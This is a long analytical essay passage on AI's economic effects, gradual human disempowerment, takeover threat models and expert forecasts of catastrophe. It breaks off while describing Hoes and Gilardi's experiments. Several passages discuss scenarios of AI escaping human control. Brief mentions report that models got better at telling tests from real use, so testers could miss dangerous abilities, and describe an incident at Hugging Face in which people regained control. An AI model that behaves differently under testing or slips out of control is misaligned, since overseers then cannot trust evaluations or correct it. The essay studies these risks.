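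Workers' reports suggest that Acemoglu's limit is too low. By mid-2026, American workers reported that AI saved them up to 2.2 per cent of their hours. If employers turned all that time into extra output, and labour makes up about 60 per cent of costs, productivity would already be about 1.3 per cent higher, twice his limit for the whole decade. Workers surely spend some of the saved time on things other than work, and they may misjudge how much they save. But productivity would reach his limit even if only half of the reported time became extra output.

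National statistics are harder to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, so fewer workers than expected had produced the output. But productivity varies from year to year for many reasons. According to the running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the gains appear mostly in small-scale studies, and it is too early for coding agents to show up in national figures.

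Acemoglu's headline figure also leaves out some of AI's possible effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* begins its criticism with the four ways his paper lists for AI to affect productivity. The figure covers only two of them, automating tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It includes nothing for faster scientific discovery, an omission that seemed reasonable in early 2024 but seems much less so after the mathematical results of 2026. His multiplication is still a useful check on grand forecasts, since a modest saving on a twentieth of all tasks can't transform an economy.

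### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Suh model cases much further down the table. In their model, people can save and build more machines, which helps workers because plentiful machinery makes human labour scarce again. Wages then depend on whether automation outpaces investment. They simulate four versions of the model.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, by roughly 2% a year |
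| Baseline | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline and aggressive scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year after the collapse, doubling about every four years, while wages stay flat. The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. They are inputs to the model, so the simulations are not evidence of when full automation will arrive or how likely it is.

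Whether wages keep growing or collapse permanently depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. Korinek's later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), names the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. If there is a hardest task, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will collapse however much people save. If there is always a harder task, people will always have work that machines can't do, and wages can rise forever, provided automation doesn't outpace investment. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages would still collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrank by more than 18 per cent a year.

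One argument for a maximum is that the human brain has finite computing power. An argument against it is that people have always invented new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the reply and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all of these could do the new job as soon as it existed. This seems right about office work but is less convincing about manual work, because robots lag far behind.

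People might also reserve some jobs for themselves, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these would keep wages growing. But even an endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee wage growth. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model and gave it a tenth of output, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years workers were no longer scarce.

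Acemoglu's results don't contradict Korinek and Suh's, because he assumes that machines profitably take over about 5% of tasks in a decade, while they model what happens as the share approaches 100%. If superintelligence is remote, the effect is likely to be closer to Acemoglu's result, though perhaps several times larger.

### Who gains and who pays so far

In both models, income that workers lose goes to whoever owns the machines. In 2025, the richest tenth of American households already held nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned company shares and mutual funds, while the poorest half held about 1 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Investors had valued it at $965 billion six months earlier. After subtracting about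 $81 billion of new money, its owners had gained about $700 billion on paper, though the price could fall. Pension savers also hold some shares in AI companies, but a young programmer who can't find a first job probably owns almost none.

AI also costs consumers money. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops, and the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 per cent this year and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

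The 29 per cent figure probably overstates the increase for any particular phone, because an average also rises when the cheapest models disappear. Losing those models is the more serious harm, because many people in poorer countries have no computer other than a cheap phone and get little of the money that data centres bring in.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent so far, because most of the spending goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6 per cent. Spread evenly, that would be roughly $1,400 per American household, more than most families will lose to higher phone prices. But the gain is not spread evenly, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". For now the boom consists mostly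 of construction and rising share prices, which can reverse.

### The scale of the China shock

American job losses from Chinese imports illustrate the effects of a moderate economic shock. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that this competition led to the loss of 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2 per cent of the total. The country as a whole probably still gained slightly. In 2019, Lorenzo Caliendo and colleagues put the overall benefit at about 0.2 per cent.

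The losses fell heavily on particular places, such as furniture-making towns in Tennessee and North Carolina. Few people who lost work moved away. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2021 that employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge in imports levelled off. So a shock that barely shows in national totals can damage a town for a generation, even when it makes goods cheaper for everyone else.

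If AI had caused the loss of all 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing, the loss would be similar in size to the one caused by imports. Office workers mostly live in cities with many employers, which should help them find other work. But a better AI model is available to every office with an internet connection on the day of its release, whereas imports hit one industry after another over a decade. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario would be far worse than either loss, because it would affect everyone who lives on a wage.

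### How lost wages could become lost control

Even that collapse would leave plenty to go round. In the table, the economy produces five times as much per worker when machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks, so a government could tax the owners of the machines and make everyone richer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would keep doing so once they no longer needed people's work. They argue in six steps:

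1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
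5. Trouble spreads between them, as when a rich company lobbies for weaker rules and grows richer.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to please people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march instead of shooting them, and the East German government fell soon afterwards. A government with automated police would not have to rely on people who might refuse.

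Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a destructive idea could keep spreading even after the people it harms are gone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable. Only the second threatens lives, though Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself.

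Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any AI seizing it, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Most of the objections to the hostile superintelligence scenario, including those about motives, therefore don't apply to their argument. But the loss of power they describe still requires AI that can replace people at almost everything, so it is no nearer than the wage collapse.

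It also weakens the switch-off argument. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, describes people handing over important systems "willingly and enthusiastically" because doing so works. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, then 100 fewer patients would be saved each week if it were turned off. The essay also describes how the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison when he died in 1931. Critics said this would endanger lives and waste tens of millions of dollars, so the president asked people to dim their lights for a minute instead. Companies already hesitate to withdraw a profitable model, and customers who relied on an AI in this way would have good reasons to object too.

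The essay assumes that competition favours whoever checks least. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI, but one studies each recommendation while the other just follows them and makes far more money. In real markets, firms that check too little sometimes lose heavily. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and ended its independence, though its rivals continued to use automated trading.

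### Ownership, votes and resistance

Owning the machines would not necessarily keep people in charge. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* concedes that humanity might live off AI's output like landlords, and that this may be close to the best outcome. But most people own too little capital to live on, and owning shares doesn't guarantee control. Under the structure Anthropic set out before its share sale, for example, public shareholders have almost no say in running the company. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims to property, so ownership protects them only as long as the state does.

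Voting might give people that protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally responsible, answers the fear of disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits to those who lose their jobs. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect present democratic institutions to control technology companies and their AI. The forced withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 showed that this claim goes too far.

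Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that redistribution solves the economic problem by giving the state more power, just as it has less reason to listen to its citizens. If citizens live on government payments instead of funding the government through taxes, they depend on it rather than the other way around. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, concludes that governments should pass such a tax now, before they lose the incentive to do so.

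The oil comparison is weaker than either paper suggests. *Position* claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the World Bank classes both as high-income countries. Their citizens lack political power much more than they lack money, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed oil producers over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists disagree. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so no oil state shows what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

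Pensioners are also a problem for the theory. Most no longer work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups that politicians are most afraid to offend. Votes evidently protect people who produce little. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and it is hard to say how much of pensioners' protection comes from that.

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for counting the feedback that makes matters worse but neglecting the feedback that would slow them down, such as people fighting back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security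 may help it absorb job losses with less social tension.

This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human power less likely. It doesn't make the future much safer, since Jedlička expects the alternative may be serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. The textile workers are also an awkward precedent, because the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. British workers later won the vote and better conditions, but by then factories and armies needed them. Kulveit and colleagues are asking what happens when nobody needs human workers or soldiers.

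### Collapse through accumulated damage

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, connects economic harm to catastrophe in another way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual fear, that a superintelligence will cause one abrupt disaster, a decisive risk. She proposes an alternative, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from multiple AI systems gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

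In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have blocked the taxes needed for a basic income. Fake videos have destroyed trust in news, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. In a healthier world, the attack might have caused a terrible month. Here, markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate and drift into war.

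Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in ruin, whereas under gradual disempowerment the economy might still be growing quickly after people had lost all influence. Her scenario also requires less advanced AI, because no system in it has to outperform the best humans at nearly everything. It could therefore happen sooner, but it is much less clear whether such damage could be permanent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how quickly disruption can spread. But world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year, so the pandemic is better evidence of resilience than of irreversible collapse.

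She also accepts that it is hard to predict how the harms will interact, and treats this as a reason to monitor them. Her paper doesn't say how much damage would be too much, so nobody can tell whether a society is approaching that point. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from bank to bank. The network would be worth having even if her hypothesis is wrong, because fraud, unemployment and attacks on power grids do harm whether or not they add up to a collapse.

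## What experts forecast for catastrophe and for the economy

Economic models describe what would happen if machines took over most work, but not how likely that is. Stories of takeover and collapse don't give probabilities either. There are no past cases to count, so researchers ask people to guess. The answers depend heavily on whom they ask, which event they describe and what deadline they set.

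### Surveys from 2008 to 2023

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at a July 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 5 per cent for superintelligent AI and 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons. For a nanotechnology accident, the category closest to grey goo, it was 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the estimate for weapons.

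The figures are rough. The median for extinction through all wars combined was 4 per cent, slightly lower than the median for nanotechnology weapons alone, even though war is the most obvious occasion for using them. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that biases had probably affected the results. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events over a few months or years. The institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI specialist gave this a 12 per cent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster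 about 2 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

The gap was smaller for extinction from any cause, which specialists put at 6 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups debated for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. Unfamiliarity with each other's arguments therefore doesn't explain their disagreement.

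In autumn 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent. The question covers more than extinction and sets no date, so this figure can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3 per cent.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

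The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that ended on 10 June. The survey used the tournament's definition of an AI catastrophe but covered two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent.

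Most of these experts seem to think that very capable AI is coming but that it probably won't kill a tenth of humanity. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required a system that beats nearly all professionals at most of their desk work. Assuming it arrives, their median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. More than half the experts also expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

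Experts and superforecasters are much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent. Both groups thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, which is far above the panel's estimate. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of a less severe event by 2050. Hubinger can see unreleased models and internal research, which is a reason to take him seriously. But people who think AI is harmless rarely take jobs preventing its harms, so someone in his job is likely to give a high figure. Other insiders may disagree with him.

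Bengio and colleagues gave no overall probability. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a serious loss of control but were improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. The attack on Hugging Face five months later makes the February judgement less reassuring, even though people regained control.

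### Forecasts for the economy

The best recent economic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, while official and private forecasters typically expect 2 per cent or less. The economists expected only a small fall in labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work), and an ageing population would cause a fall anyway.

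Karger and colleagues then asked the economists to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist still expected economic growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. Labour force participation would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and AI would cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth, a level of inequality last seen before the Second World War.

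Those losses are large, but Korinek and Suh's model is far more extreme, with wages collapsing and the economy growing 18 per cent a year. The economists' ranges for growth ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year. They cited slow adoption, policy responses and infrastructure bottlenecks. They may be right, or they may have struggled to imagine an economy unlike any they have studied.

Karger and colleagues found that long-run disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The release of a dramatically better model would therefore leave most of the disagreement about jobs unresolved. Bengio and colleagues reported a similar division among economists, some of whom expected new jobs to replace the lost ones while others expected much lower employment and wages.

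As with extinction, an insider is more alarmed about unemployment than the typical expert. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, so it would have to rise very fast to reach that range in time.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the slow one 39 per cent. The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Its published summary has no figure for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between those two. Weighting the panel's forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives an overall chance of between 3 and 7 per cent by 2100. This estimate is only approximate because it combines forecasts from two different groups.

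### Both dangers on one scale

Most surveys cover catastrophe or the economy but not both. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 dangers from AI on a single scale. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

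The experts estimated that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people didn't intend, had about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. With sensible, affordable precautions, the estimate fell to 9 per cent. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment was still 11 per cent with those precautions. Some experts thought inequality was too deeply rooted for such measures to remove.

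The two-point gap is weak evidence that economic harm is the greater danger, because the margins of error are several points wide. The scale also counts very different things as catastrophes, including a million deaths, $100 billion of financial losses and the collapse of democratic norms. If the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing would each have paid $70,000 a year, the lost pay would exceed $100 billion in a year, but few people would consider that as bad as a million deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also defines the economic category broadly, including worse jobs and exploitative dependence on employers.

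The Delphi probabilities also seem high next to the panel's. The Delphi experts gave each of 18 dangers at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that any AI-driven event would kill even 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. Part of the difference may be because only the Delphi scale counts gradual harms, such as the erosion of privacy.

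The table puts the main forecasts together. The answers are medians, except for the Delphi study's, which are averages.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by nanotechnology weapons | 2100 | 5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by nanotechnology accident | 2100 | 0.5% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
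| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No date | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, after slow progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
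| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI, with precautions | 2030 | 9% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, with precautions | 2030 | 11% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | American growth, all things considered | 2050 | 2.5% a year |
| Economists, 2025–26 | American growth, after rapid progress | 2050 | 3.5% a year |
| Economists, 2025–26 | Labour force participation, after rapid progress | 2050 | 55% (now 62%) |
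| Economists, 2025–26 | Wealth share of the richest tenth, after rapid progress | 2050 | 80% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, after slow / rapid progress | 2031 | $46 billion / $70 billion |

The catastrophe forecasts are probabilities, while most of the economic forecasts estimate how large a change will be. The economists estimated how far labor force participation would probably fall, but not how likely it was that most people would be unable to earn a living. So these surveys can't show whether an economic collapse is more likely than an AI catastrophe. They do show that the typical expert expects modest economic change and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible.

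### Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

In a survey that accompanied the tournament, college graduates gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The institute later asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

Neither 5 per cent nor 1 in 15 million deserves much trust as an answer. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5 per cent because it is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100. The same person picks a far smaller number when shown the odds of a lightning strike, because 1 in 20 looks enormous by comparison. But 1 in 15 million is hard to defend, since Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that asteroids and comets alone have about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an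 existential catastrophe in a century.

Specialists' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of its question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question about extinction or disempowerment from AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely, because the general question already includes it. Different people answered the two versions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. The researchers' dates varied even more. Their median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

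Results also depend on how researchers combine the answers. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 50 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the average is about 5 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5 per cent, but a very worried minority raised the average to about 16 per cent. Headlines that quote the average therefore mostly reflect that minority's view.

Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risks because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 1 per cent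 scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01 per cent scores 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first forecast is a hundred times the second. Even if the true chance were 1 per cent, forecasters would need about 300 similar cases to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one catastrophe.

The 2022 tournament tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That discourages careless answers, but it also gives people a reason to stay close to the consensus.

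The mix of people surveyed may have biased the forecasts in different directions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the dangers in their own field. In the survey of economists and AI professionals, only about 3 per cent of the experts invited finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. They earned their reputation on short-term questions, where predicting little change is often wise, and that habit could mislead them about something new.

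### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that this would happen by 2025, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

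Later forecasts have had the same problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI had solved two by November 2026. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

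The worried specialists were less wrong about mathematics, but the tournament doesn't support inferring from this that they are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with answers, the institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk. Specialists had also been too optimistic about green technology, expecting clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 when it cost $7.50. They may expect too much of new technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

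The forecasters' record is more useful for judging when AI will gain new abilities. They have repeatedly expected these abilities later than they arrived, so it is hard to argue that experts as a group exaggerate the pace of progress. The pace also affects their risk estimates, because the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent after rapid progress and 2 per cent after slow progress. Anyone who thinks the results of 2026 point towards rapid progress should give more weight to the higher figure. But that figure is still a guess about what such machines would do, which mathematics competitions do not test.

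### What became of the nanotechnology estimate

In 2008, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI seemed equally likely to end humanity. In 2022, the tournament's main questions about human-made disasters covered nuclear weapons, disease and AI, but had no separate category for nanotechnology.

A sceptic can take this as a warning about today's AI estimates. In the same survey, well-informed people put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent, the same figure they gave for a technology that then made almost no progress, and they had no better method for estimating the risk from AI. Perhaps people answer 5 per cent when a story is vivid and their colleagues take it seriously. If so, today's AI figures may look just as odd in twenty years.

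The other reading is that the 2008 participants could still be right, because their forecasts ran to 2100. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, a 5 per cent chance by 2100 would imply only about 1 per cent by now, so the absence of a disaster shows very little. On this view, researchers were following the evidence when they lost interest in nanotechnology weapons but kept worrying about AI, since the chemistry made little progress while AI advanced faster than forecasters expected.

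The second reading is stronger on whether AI deserves more concern than nanotechnology, but the first is right that the numbers' precision is doubtful. The median probability given for extinction by AI was 5 per cent at the 2008 conference and 3 per cent among the tournament's specialists in 2022, and in 2023 AI researchers gave 5 per cent for a somewhat broader outcome. These were different people answering different questions. Still, the typical estimate hardly moved in those fifteen years, while AI went from struggling to recognise a cat in a photograph to holding a conversation. The estimate seems to reflect how convincing people find the argument for takeover more than any measurement, and it could as easily be too low as too high.

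## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from economic harm

Warnings of extinction could do harm even if nobody can tell how likely extinction is, because they may keep people from dealing with something else. The distraction argument has three premises:

1. People have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Catastrophe takes more than its share.
3. Present harms get less attention as a result.

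In November 2026, two months after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick said that if people panic about AI killing everyone, they won't be able to talk about anything else. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mollick thought people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he was really worried about "1,000 other things", including jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

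His proposal fits the payroll records, in which young workers fared worse mainly where AI automates work. But he gave no evidence that talk of extinction had held the proposal back.

Economic harm can get a smaller share of the attention paid to AI and still get more attention than before. Suppose a legislature used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all of it on jobs. After a scare about extinction, it spends 40 hours on AI, 15 of them on jobs. The share for jobs has fallen from 100 per cent to under 40, but legislators spend five more hours on jobs than they used to. The extra hours came from other subjects, such as farming or roads. So critics have to show that economic harm gets less attention than it otherwise would, not just that extinction gets a lot.

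Even then, a takeover would be no less likely, just as a patient's broken wrist doesn't make the lump on his neck harmless.

### Who gains from the warnings

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, thinks talk of extinction is a deliberate distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites remarks she made at a human rights conference in June 2023. She regarded the story of existential threat as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and she doubted the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it.

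O'Sullivan develops this view in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay. He argues that AI companies present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and control by a few people. Meanwhile, he writes, handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers and automatically fire those who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

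O'Sullivan also complains that discussions of AI and work go straight to whether machines will eliminate all jobs. If he is right, forecasts of mass unemployment can be a distraction too. Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that people tend to escalate everything about AI "because that gets attention". The harm with the best evidence is a slow fall in hiring among 23-year-olds, which makes a weaker headline than a prediction that nobody will have work.

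A company may not gain by saying its product might kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Events in 2026 support both sides. The warnings evidently didn't scare off investors, who paid a high price for Anthropic's shares two months after its own researchers talked of extinction. But in June, officials had forced the company to withdraw its best models because they thought the models were dangerous.

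If the companies hoped people would trust them as guardians, they failed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### The missing causal links

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it diverts anything from addressing present harms.

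Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But it is simpler to attribute both the investment and the alarm to the release of ChatGPT than to attribute the investment to the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies can keep discussion fixed on the future. In February 2024, for example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive had to call the pictures unacceptable.

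They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about AI takeover may think this would achieve nothing.

Their criticism of the causal claims is persuasive, but their evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention is thin. It consists mainly of a few laws, Google searches and the continued funding of AI ethics groups, all from 2024 or earlier. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. A lack of evidence for a distraction doesn't rule one out, so it helps that an experiment has tested for one.

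### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present dangers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
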